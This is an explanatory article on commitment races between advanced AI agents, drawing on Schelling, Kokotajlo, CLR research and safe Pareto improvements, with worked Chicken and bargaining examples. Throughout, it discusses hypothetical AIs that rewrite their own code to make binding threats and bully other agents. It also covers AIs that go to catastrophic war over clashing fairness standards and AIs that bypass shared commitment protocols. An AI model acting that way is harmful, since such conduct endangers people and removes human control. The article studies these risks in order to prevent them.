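# Commitment races and bargaining failure between advanced AI agents

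## Why would rational agents rush to commit, and how can that end in disaster?

In a commitment race, each of several agents (people, firms, states or AI systems) gains by committing to a course of action before it learns what the others have committed to. An agent that commits first can often force the rest to adapt, so each has a reason to hurry, and agents that hurry can end up making demands that cannot all be met. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in 2019 and argued that advanced AI systems could fall into it. Some critics hold that capable agents would solve the problem themselves, and other researchers have developed a partial remedy called safe Pareto improvements. The underlying ideas are older and come from the economics of bargaining and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

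### The game of Chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other. Each can Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The table shows the payoffs, which measure how good each result is for each driver, with the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other driver Swerves | Other driver Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two obvious ones, each with one driver Daring and the other Swerving. The driver who Dares gets 5 and would get only 3 by Swerving, while the driver who Swerves gets 1 and would get −9 by Daring. If both Swerve, either could get 5 instead of 3 by Daring, so that is not an equilibrium. The drivers prefer different equilibria, and they can't tell from the payoffs which one to play. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

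The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If the other driver Dares with probability p, a driver expects a payoff of 5 − 14p from Daring and 3 − 2p from Swerving. The two are equal at p = 1/6. When both drivers Dare with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each expects a payoff of 8/3 (about 2.67), and they crash, on average, once in 36 meetings.

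A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. Moving from the crash to any other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement, but moving from (5, 1) to (3, 3) is not, because the first driver loses 2. The crash is a simple model of bargaining failure, an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached.

Now suppose one driver tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. This is a commitment, a binding restriction that an agent places on its own future behaviour. A commitment is credible if others can tell that it will hold. If the second driver sees the wheel being thrown out, they will Swerve, because that gives them 1 and going straight gives them −9. If they don't see it, the first driver has given up the power to steer and gained nothing.

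In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that giving up options, or even all control over one's later actions, can be an advantage. He conceded that the idea "seems to be a hard one to swallow". One of his examples is the secret ballot, which protects a voter from threats because he cannot prove how he voted.

Schelling's earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), gives an example. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller could have committed to accepting no less than $19,000 in the same way, so each side wants to commit first.

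Schelling also described how this can go wrong when a buyer and seller bargain by letter. An offer binds its author once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before hearing from each other, and then there is no sale. He added that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's commitments can't deter it.

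### A race in numbers

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published source. Before a game of Chicken, each agent decides whether to commit to Dare or wait, without seeing the other's decision. An agent that waits then sees whether the other has committed, and Swerves if so. If neither has committed, both play the random equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 8/3.

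| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 8/3, 8/3 | 1, 5 |
| **Commit** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

The agents must first play another game of Chicken over who commits, so the power to commit does not settle who yields.

Suppose the other agent commits with probability q. Committing is worth 5 − 14q, and waiting is worth 8/3 − (5/3)q, so committing is the better choice when q is below 7/37, about 19%. If both agents commit with that probability, neither can gain by changing, and each expects 87/37, about 2.35, which is less than the 2.67 they would get if neither agent could commit. The chance of a crash roughly doubles, from 2.8% to 5.4%.

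The result does not depend on the assumption that uncommitted agents gamble. If two agents that had both waited could count on each other to Swerve, for 3 each, committing would be the better choice when q is below 1/6, and the race would lower each agent's expected payoff from 3 to 8/3. In other equilibria, one agent is certain to commit and the other is certain to wait. This avoids a crash, but the agents would need some prior way to settle which of them commits.

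The loss here is modest because both agents know the payoffs and how often the other commits, so they take a calculated risk. Kokotajlo worries that a race pushes agents to commit before they know such things.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, starts with an agent he calls a consequentialist, using the term more narrowly than is usual in moral philosophy. This agent chooses entirely by expected consequences and ignores how its present options came about. If a threat has made surrender the best remaining option, the agent surrenders, even if the threat was malicious.

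Consequentialists are therefore "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. They are also "cowards", because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up and so yield to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually keeps both traits in check. Even a consequentialist child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying later. But this check fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little. Kokotajlo adds that it can fail even in repeated dealings, citing the folk theorem, a result in game theory which shows that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones. The theorem is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove that the first agent to commit will get its way.

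Among agents that are both bullies and cowards, whoever commits first controls the behaviour of whoever commits later. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose one agent binds itself on Monday, and a second does so on Friday having heard nothing of the first. Monday's commitment cannot deter the second agent, so the two are headed for conflict just as if they had committed at the same moment. A consequentialist submits only to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Learning about the other side before committing is therefore dangerous, and ignorance protects the agent, much as being out of reach of the post protected Schelling's letter-writer.

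Among agents that can predict one another by reasoning, Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as an especially important case. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned particular facts, including facts about other agents' commitments. When it discovers that someone has threatened it, it does what its policy already prescribed for that discovery, even if another response would now be better. The policy covers every threat and offer that might come up, so adopting it resembles making a great many commitments at once. Consequentialists have a strong incentive to become updateless as early as they can.

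No real agent knows every consequence of what it already believes, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory, or about what other agents' programs would do, before it fixes its policy. Further thought improves the policy, but it may also reveal that another agent has already committed, and an agent that has not yet fixed its policy would yield to that commitment. The pressure to commit early is greatest in what Kokotajlo calls acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate each work out what the other would do and act on the result. He argues that other agents in effect observe one's thoughts in this setting, so bluffing is impossible and there is constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

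His example of disaster involves two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Each thinks for a while about commitment races, then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying differently. One takes it to mean demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and go to all-out war.

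Two agents can make incompatible demands even when each follows a reasonable standard of fairness. Suppose A and B are dividing ten units, each worth one point, and B has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is ten for A and five for B. That fraction is two thirds, so A gets about 6.7 and B gets 3.3. If B has committed to the first standard and A to the second, their demands add up to 11.7, more than the ten available. Each thinks the other is bullying it, though neither intended to.

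### Objections he raises himself

One of three objections Kokotajlo answers is that intelligent agents would surely not be so stupid, since even a human can see the bad outcome coming and think of a better commitment. He replies that the agents do weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of influencing others who may be learning about them, but the latter drives them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. When they commit, they may be less wise than people, at least in some respect that matters. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a shared pot grow, or taking the larger part and ending the game. Both gain if both keep passing, but each gains by taking just before the other does.

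Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, so they might be rare among AGIs too. He gives several replies. An AI could bind itself permanently by altering its own code, while hardly any human can make a lifelong commitment at will. Others would also find the AI's commitments easier to believe. Some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than humans are. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats can be more devastating and partly because they may doubt that they live among other powerful agents who would exploit weakness. Humans also do fight and threaten each other, especially under anarchy, and an AI ought to do better than humans, not just as well.

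The last objection is that an agent fooled by "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting immediately, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. He suggests looking for other arguments of that form that might mislead an AI.

The argument depends mostly on the reply to the first objection, which in turn depends on his definition of a consequentialist. An agent that refuses on principle to reward threats is not a consequentialist in his sense, so the argument does not apply to it. The later dispute is mainly about whether advanced AI agents would be like that.

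He opens the post with the warning "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". He says disastrous commitments are not the default outcome and he is not certain the problem is a big one, but he thinks the stakes justify far more thought about preventing it. By September 2020 he had added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. He writes that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than value alignment, the task of giving an AI the right goals. An AI with good goals could still end up fighting agents with other values, and its makers might then wish they had given it trivial goals.

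He credits Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski, three writers on decision theory, with describing the version of the problem that involves updatelessness and acausal bargaining before him. He first dated the discussion to 2016 and later corrected this to 2009. That year, participants in an online exchange about agents that predict one another remarked that moving second seemed to be a disadvantage, and that an agent could always avoid moving second by using less computing power.

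### What economists had already proved

The economist Vincent Crawford described a version of this trap decades earlier in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), which turned Schelling's account into a formal model. Two bargainers simultaneously choose whether to attempt a commitment and how much of a surplus to demand. If their demands clash, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Crawford proved that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

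Deadlock is harder to avoid when commitments are weak, because a bold demand works when the side making it cannot back down and the other side can. If most commitments fail, the other side probably can. Rohan Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011) re-proves this result in a simpler setting, where backing down carries either no penalty or one larger than the value of the whole pie. If the large penalty has a probability below one half, every equilibrium risks deadlock. At any probability strictly between zero and one, at least one equilibrium does. For example, at a probability of 40%, Dutta constructs an equilibrium in which each side demands 70% of the pie and backs down if it can do so without penalty. Both sides are stuck 16% of the time, and each expects 42% of the pie, compared with 50% from an even split.

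The result depends on the model's assumptions. In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, which Dutta discusses, each commitment attempt holds with a fixed probability. Both sides then demand everything, and they clash whenever both attempts hold. Dutta objects that it is unclear why a failed attempt should force a bargainer to yield regardless of what the other side does. In his own model, each side's cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Deadlock then disappears if the two sides face the same cost, because a greedier demand makes conceding worse for the opponent and so strengthens the opponent's commitment.

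More time to bargain also helps. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets the parties make new demands after each failed round, with a penalty for conceding that grows with the amount conceded. Every equilibrium in which the parties don't randomise their demands then ends in an efficient division, though some involve delay. If the parties would also renegotiate any plan that wastes value, they agree immediately.

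How much of this applies to AI agents depends on what their commitments would be like. If an AI can bind itself securely by rewriting its own code, Crawford's strongest result no longer applies, because that result depends on commitments that will probably fail. A closer match is a case Ellingsen and Miettinen treat separately, in which commitment attempts carry a small cost and never fail. Three outcomes remain in that case. One side takes the whole surplus in two of them, and conflict is highly probable in the third. The race in Chicken has the same structure, but the risk of collision is lower because a crash is so much worse than a lost sale.

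The reassuring results transfer less easily to advanced AI agents. An agent that has bound itself permanently cannot soften its demand in a later round. Another common route to agreement is for the costs of backing down to be fixed and known to both sides. Nadine Chlaß and Topi Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that the outcome is then efficient and commitment typically affects only who gets what. AI agents that can read each other's code might meet that condition, but only if they read before they commit, and in a race, waiting to read first puts an agent at a disadvantage. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a model with many parties, an inefficient equilibrium always exists when agreement has to be unanimous, while under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. Powerful agents that can each start a war look more like the unanimous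 case.

People in laboratory experiments do better than the theory predicts, apparently because they share a standard. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide €12, with €2 for the proposer and nothing for the responder if they failed to agree. When the responder could commit beforehand, theory predicted a demand for €10, but responders asked for about half. When both sides could commit simultaneously, their demands still clustered around an even split, and in the late rounds almost no money was lost to disagreement.

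Bargainers can also share more than one standard of fairness. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets, one typically playing for a $5 prize and the other for $20. Splitting the tickets equally looked fair, but so did equalizing expected winnings. Between 8% and 33% of pairs reached no agreement, depending on the experimental condition. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when it was not common knowledge what each knew. Those pairs could exchange messages and revise their offers until the deadline, whereas Kokotajlo's two AIs would have bound themselves to their different standards years before they met.

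## Would more capable AI agents avoid the problem by themselves?

A fight usually destroys something, so both sides could do better by agreeing beforehand to the division the fight would produce. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call it a puzzle that intelligent agents would ever miss such a deal. More capable agents ought to be better at finding these deals, which is the main reason to expect the problem to go away.

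### Why capable agents might still fight

Much of the case for doubting that they would comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. CLR's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Jesse Clifton, 2020), starts from three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for wars between rational states. The two sides may be unable to bind themselves to a peaceful settlement. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and gain by misrepresenting them. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

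Clifton thinks the last of these is the least plausible. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each, fighting costs each side 3, and the first country would win 70% of the time. Fighting gives them 4 and 0 on average. If they agree on the odds, perhaps because both trust the same war simulator, they can instead award the territory by a random draw with those odds, which gives them 7 and 3 on average.

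AI might also ease the other two difficulties. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that an AI could let the other side inspect copies of it, or that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. An inspector would still need to tell a true copy from a fake. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, also from CLR, adds that early competition between AIs may make such technologies risky to adopt, and that the computations may be too hard.

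Even agents that could commit and disclose perfectly might make incompatible commitments, because the ability to commit is part of what causes a commitment race. Clifton points out that being easy to observe can help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device before building its own. But a commitment is also more valuable when the rival can see it, as with the driver who threw out the steering wheel.

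Anthony DiGiovanni, a CLR researcher, thinks people often confuse this problem with an easier one, the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they can read each other's code, each can commit to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment. Both want the same outcome and need only a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, they want different outcomes (DiGiovanni 2023, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*). Both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds as a war than with the war itself, but if war is destructive enough, both would also do better with a deal that gives one side nearly everything. Greater capability doesn't settle which of these deals they choose.

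### A model of two AIs bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides bargaining between two agents, Alice and Bob, into two phases. They might be disputing shares of computing power, a legal settlement, or the values of a successor they are training together.

In the first phase, each agent chooses a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the demands clash. A program can take the other side's program into account, so it can contain conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side has committed to. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if he disagrees.

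This phase lasts until each knows which program the other has committed to. Until then, each agent has three kinds of move:

- It can commit, either to a complete program or to something looser, such as never accepting less than half, or leaving later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.
- It can open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, such as a server that both trust.
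- It can prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to make commitments credible.

In the second phase, the agents report their demands and what they will do if there is no deal. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each agent does what it reported, which could be walking away or going to war.

The race happens in the first phase. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet make it credible. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, which is worth doing only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can show him that it won't by closing the channel through which she would learn of his commitment. But if Bob closes his channel too, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

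DiGiovanni leaves out private information, doubtful commitments, reputation and the choices of human developers. He also doesn't assume, as game theory often does, that the agents reach an equilibrium or at least have accurate beliefs about each other. Inaccurate beliefs can make the race much more dangerous. In the first version of the Chicken race above, committing was the better choice when the other agent's chance of committing was below about 19%. If each agent mistakenly puts the other's chance at 10%, both commit and are certain to crash.

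*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a simple example of such a collision. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they can, both successors are committed to demands that add up to 120%.

Each AI could instead demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But if Bob knows that Alice will take whatever is left when their demands clash, he can demand 90% and leave her with 10%. Alice may therefore prefer to commit to 60% unconditionally, and Bob may reason the same way.

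### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Perhaps Alice can discourage greed without refusing every greedy demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, described a way to do this in his serial novel *planecrash*. Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, explains it with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

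When two agents split $10, a responder who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing whenever the offer is lower. Yudkowsky's responder sometimes accepts low offers. It accepts $4 with a probability just below 5/6, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. It accepts $1, which would leave the proposer $9, with a probability just below 5/9.

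The same method works in Chicken. With the payoffs given earlier, two drivers average 3 each if they take turns Daring or both Swerve. A driver who sees that the other has committed to Dare can Swerve with a probability just below 6/7, which brings the other's expected payoff just below 3. If a crash is worse, the threatened driver can Swerve more often with the same effect. In Samin's version, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and the threatened driver Swerves 97% of the time. However rarely the threatened driver refuses to Swerve, the aggressor's expected loss from those refusals must be at least as large as the gain it hoped for.

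If the two sides disagree about what is fair, some conflict remains. Suppose each side thinks its own fair share is 60%. Each then thinks the other deserves 40%, so it accepts a demand for 60% with a probability just below 40/60, or two thirds. Whichever side proposes, the offer fails more than a third of the time, and on average more than a third of the value is lost. The proposer expects less than 40% of the total and the responder less than 27%. If each side thought its fair share was 55%, offers would fail a little over 18% of the time.

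A proposer that knew the responder's policy and cared only about its own payoff would concede the 60% and take a certain 40%, so the deterrent works if the proposer adapts to it. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that it will. The responder has deliberately chosen a policy that does not depend on the proposer's, and the proposer may have done the same, committing to its demand earlier, when it expected a softer opponent. The refusal policy would then make that commitment a mistake but could not prevent it, because the proposer had already committed.

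The policy would also work if nearly all powerful agents adopted it and agreed on what was fair. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents may have to bargain before they are extremely capable, and two agents with the same decision theory may still model a dispute differently. There is also no single best bargaining method that every agent would discover, because the best method depends on whom the agent expects to face. An AI that has mostly dealt with pushovers will learn different lessons from one that has mostly dealt with hard bargainers.

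Samin answers that the target should respond to a demand in the same way whether or not the other side can still change it. If agents could make others give in by making themselves unable to back down, more of them would do it. A critic replying to Samin points out that both sides can reason this way. Targets want to be known for always refusing and threateners for always threatening, whatever the other side does. Cooperation among targets might give them the advantage, but other factors could favor the threateners.

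The proposal also has practical gaps. If the target knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises never giving in, which guarantees conflict with an agent that has already committed. Repeated offers are also a problem. If a proposer demands $9, which the responder accepts half the time, and offers an even split after each refusal, the proposer averages $7, more than the $5 from an even split. Samin suggests rejecting the first offer from anyone who might make another, explaining the policy to them, and applying it only to their final offer.

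Yudkowsky had proposed in 2013 that each side list fallback deals, each less fair to itself than the last and also worse for the other side. If its fair deal gave both sides 100, the next might give it 98 and the other side 99. The two lists should meet at a deal that wastes something but is better than a fight, and neither side gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that a side may still refuse to take part. If it expects its opponent to back down, it won't want a procedure that makes conflict less damaging, since the opponent might then demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

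### Agents that cannot be pressured by what they learn

Another reason for optimism is that updateless agents don't seem to need to hurry, because they can wait and still do what an earlier version of themselves would have wanted to commit to. In a comment on a post by Martín Soto, Yudkowsky writes that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless another agent is punishing it specifically for what it has learned.

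Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that updateless agents can learn whatever they like, but worries that they must decide in advance which facts will affect their actions. In Chicken, a rival can exploit a driver known to Dare only if the other Swerves, but a driver who always Dares will crash into anyone else who does the same.

Which policy looks better depends on how likely the driver first thought the other was to yield. If two updateless agents both started with a high estimate, both will Dare. Soto argues that no rule for choosing what to respond to is best for all starting beliefs. An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because its choice would depend on what it had learned, and others could exploit that dependence.

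DiGiovanni grants that the right kind of updatelessness could prevent commitments that are merely ill-considered. An agent could ask what its earlier self would have wanted had it known about the ideas it overlooked. This might save the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example if each had never thought of the other's standard of fairness. But if both deliberately avoid responding to each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. DiGiovanni also doubts that an agent could easily convince others that it was updateless.

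This reply seems correct but incomplete. Updatelessness removes the need to commit before thinking, which was central to Kokotajlo's account, but it does not make two agents' demands compatible. It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compares them to gamblers who bet too much on their first estimates and may not last long, though agents that always adapt may lose their resources to bullies.

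### Making every commitment wait

A shared institution could make hasty commitments less dangerous. Under the proposed Boomerang protocol, agents would register their commitments on a common system, such as a blockchain or a system run by an international body. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, and the agent could withdraw it before then.

Suppose the period is one minute. Alice registers a commitment to Dare one second after the start. Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same a second later. Before her minute is up, Alice submits a decision to keep or withdraw her commitment, in a code that nobody can read until later. Bob does likewise, but because his commitment came second, he may make his decision depend on hers. Alice submits "keep" and Bob submits "withdraw if Alice doesn't". When the decisions are revealed, Alice Dares and Bob Swerves. A similar delay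 could help the two AIs that each demanded 60%, provided it lasted longer than they needed to verify each other's commitments.

The order of registration matters, so agents would still race to register first. But they would have time to discover a clash, and another rule would let them replace a hasty arrangement with one both preferred. Several other rules are meant to prevent new races. Agents can't end the waiting period early, because then they would race to do so. They would also have to wait before submitting their final decisions, since a very quick submission would hint that the agent did not intend to withdraw.

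Alice would like to announce early that she won't withdraw, so the protocol lets anyone who knows her decision in advance cancel her commitment. She might get around this by telling Bob her decision and paying a trusted intermediary to encode and submit it, so that Bob believes her but can't prove what she submitted. Bob might Dare anyway, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

The hardest part would be making the protocol the easiest way to commit. An AI that can bind itself by rewriting its own code can bypass it, and agents that never communicate can't use it. Powerful agents would therefore need to adopt the protocol and penalise commitments made outside it, preferably before any of them knew who would be fastest to commit.

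### Leaving the problem to a superintelligence

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, would have plenty of time to commit. It would only have to do so before looking at the other side's commitment and before its own thinking became too elaborate for the other side to predict. It could use that time to work out a moderate demand that was likely to be compatible with the other side's.

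If the demands overlapped slightly, each side would destroy part of the other's share instead of starting a war. In the post's example, both demand 51% of a pie. Each cuts the other down to 49%, then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%. The damage grows quickly as the demands rise. Under the same rule, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%, so the scheme depends on superintelligences making very similar guesses about what is fair.

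The post's author at one point gave the solution a 75% chance of working, then reported a potentially fatal flaw three days later. An agent that refuses to yield might benefit from making an exception for opponents that committed before they could learn of the exception. Yielding to them avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged them to commit because they didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, their opponents can benefit from committing early, while still ignorant of the exception. The author still thinks the scheme could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

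Kokotajlo is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory, and he worries that an AI might not find it in time. Choosing purely by consequences works well for an agent acting alone and in many dealings with others, so an AI might have little reason to abandon it early on. By the time it could turn itself into a more sophisticated agent, it might already be caught in a commitment race. An AI might protect itself by committing early to keep learning while avoiding thoughts about what potentially hostile agents might do, but this would work only if it made the commitment before it had learned too much about them.

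Soto questions the assumption that enough intelligence will solve any problem. As an AI gets better at Go, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to gain at each other's expense. Soto accepts that the ability to cooperate might grow faster, in which case greater intelligence would solve the problem. He gives a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences could easily coordinate without falling into commitment races, though he also thinks most strategic thinking is probably safe in practice.

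A commenter argued to DiGiovanni that the problem could be left to future AIs, because they will be better at decision theory, have strong reasons to solve it and know the situation they are in. DiGiovanni replied that some of the work can wait, but less than the commenter suggested. The first AIs to face a commitment race may never have thought about one, and their skill at other problems may not carry over. Their human developers may already have made bad commitments on their behalf. Cooperative commitments may also take time to make credible, so an AI that discovers the right one late may be unable to use it.

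He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because greedy demands are risky and a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he objects to treating this as nearly certain, since some AIs may have unusual values or be very confident that others will yield. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni similarly expects AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that a hasty commitment by an early AI or its developers could rule them out.

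## How can agents gain from an agreement when they cannot agree on what is fair?

Suppose two drivers could sign a binding agreement before a game of Chicken. If each expects to Dare while the other Swerves, each expects a payoff of 5. No agreement can give both that much, because their payoffs total at most 6 in any outcome. A driver who expects less still has a reason to claim to expect 5, since the claim may win better terms.

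In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, the computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that do not depend on such predictions. They proposed the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that is a Pareto improvement however they would have bargained without it. In their setting, each principal has a delegate, such as a negotiator or an AI system, that plays a game on its behalf. By default, each delegate plays the original game as well as it can. The principals can instead agree to limit the delegates' options and have them pursue different payoffs. The new game is an SPI if every principal is certain to do at least as well, by their real payoffs, as they would have if the delegates had played the original game.

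### The Demand Game

Two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's delegate decides whether to demand or yield it, and whether to raise an army.

| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
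| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

One option strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Here both options with an army strictly dominate both options without one, so the delegates will raise armies, which leaves only the four cells at the top left. Those cells form a game of Chicken in which war results if both sides make demands.

The countries agree that neither will raise an army. They also tell their delegates to act as if two unarmed demands would give each country −3, as a war would, although each would really get 1. The delegates then face the same four pairs of payoffs as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1. If one would have yielded to the other, it still yields, and the payoffs remain 2 and 0.

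The artificial penalty is essential. If the delegates pursued the real payoffs, demanding would strictly dominate yielding, so both would demand and get 1 each. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and received 2 would then be worse off under the agreement.

The countries don't need to know how likely war was. If the delegates would otherwise have played the random equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, and war would have followed in one of every 16 disputes. In that case, the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

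Neither country would want to disarm alone. Each therefore commits its delegate to play the new game only if the other country has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional commitments like these can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium, provided that default play gives each principal at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it.

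Sometimes one principal can create an SPI alone. In the 2022 journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that choose between two projects while sharing a resource. Robot 1 gains by stealing the resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. If Robot 1's owner binds it not to steal, Robot 2 can stop guarding. The owner also has Robot 1 value each combination of projects as it did before, so the commitment does not change which project they choose. If they would have settled on Robot 1's favourite project, Robot 1's payoff rises from 4 to 5 and Robot 2's from 2 to 3. The owner could instead bind Robot 1 to that project, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that forces an unfair result on it, much as people reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game.

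### Do agents play matching games alike?

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated option, and that removing such options does not change how they play. The second is that, once those options are removed, delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabelling the options and rescaling the payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means replacing each of a player's payoffs v with mv + b, where m is positive and m and b are the same for all of that player's payoffs. In standard theory, rescaling does not change the player's preferences, even among gambles.

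*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the reasoning with three versions of Chicken. The second is the first with a strictly dominated option removed, and the third is the second with every payoff doubled and then increased by 4. Every outcome of the third game is better for both players than the matching outcome of the first. Someone choosing a game for two friends can therefore pick the third over the first without knowing which equilibrium they would play in either.

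The first assumption is common in game theory, but it can fail if the delegates play repeatedly or can make further commitments. Conditional commitments, for example, can lead both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperating is strictly dominated. The principals of advanced AI agents would therefore have to settle on an SPI before the delegates made commitments of their own, or prevent the delegates from making any.

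The second assumption is easier to doubt. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which can depend on the names of the options or the setting. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that such context should count as part of the description of the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply, or requires the principals to carry the context over to the new game. They also show that the two assumptions are consistent, since both would hold if every delegate had the same kind of book, with one page of advice for each possible game structure, and followed the page that matched the game left after removing the dominated options. This does not show that real agents behave that way.

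The lottery-ticket experiments that Crawford reviewed give a reason for caution about assuming that agents play rescaled games alike. Raising one person's prize only rescales that person's payoffs, so under this assumption the pair should divide the tickets as before. But a pair who wanted equal expected winnings would divide them differently. Agents that compare their gains with each other's may also play rescaled games differently.

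### When an SPI exists

In the Demand Game, the principals found a harmless copy of the dangerous part of the game among options the delegates would never have used. Many games contain no such copy. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even with two players, so no known method is fast for every large game. The search is manageable when removing dominated options leaves only a few.

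Finding an SPI becomes much easier if the principals can invent new options and assign any result of the original game, or any lottery over its results, to each combination of options. An SPI then exists whenever the delegates might reach a result that leaves room for a Pareto improvement, and a computer can check this quickly. In ordinary Chicken, the delegates could play a hypothetical round as usual, and both would actually Swerve if its result was a crash. As in the Demand Game, they would still have to treat that result as if it were a crash.

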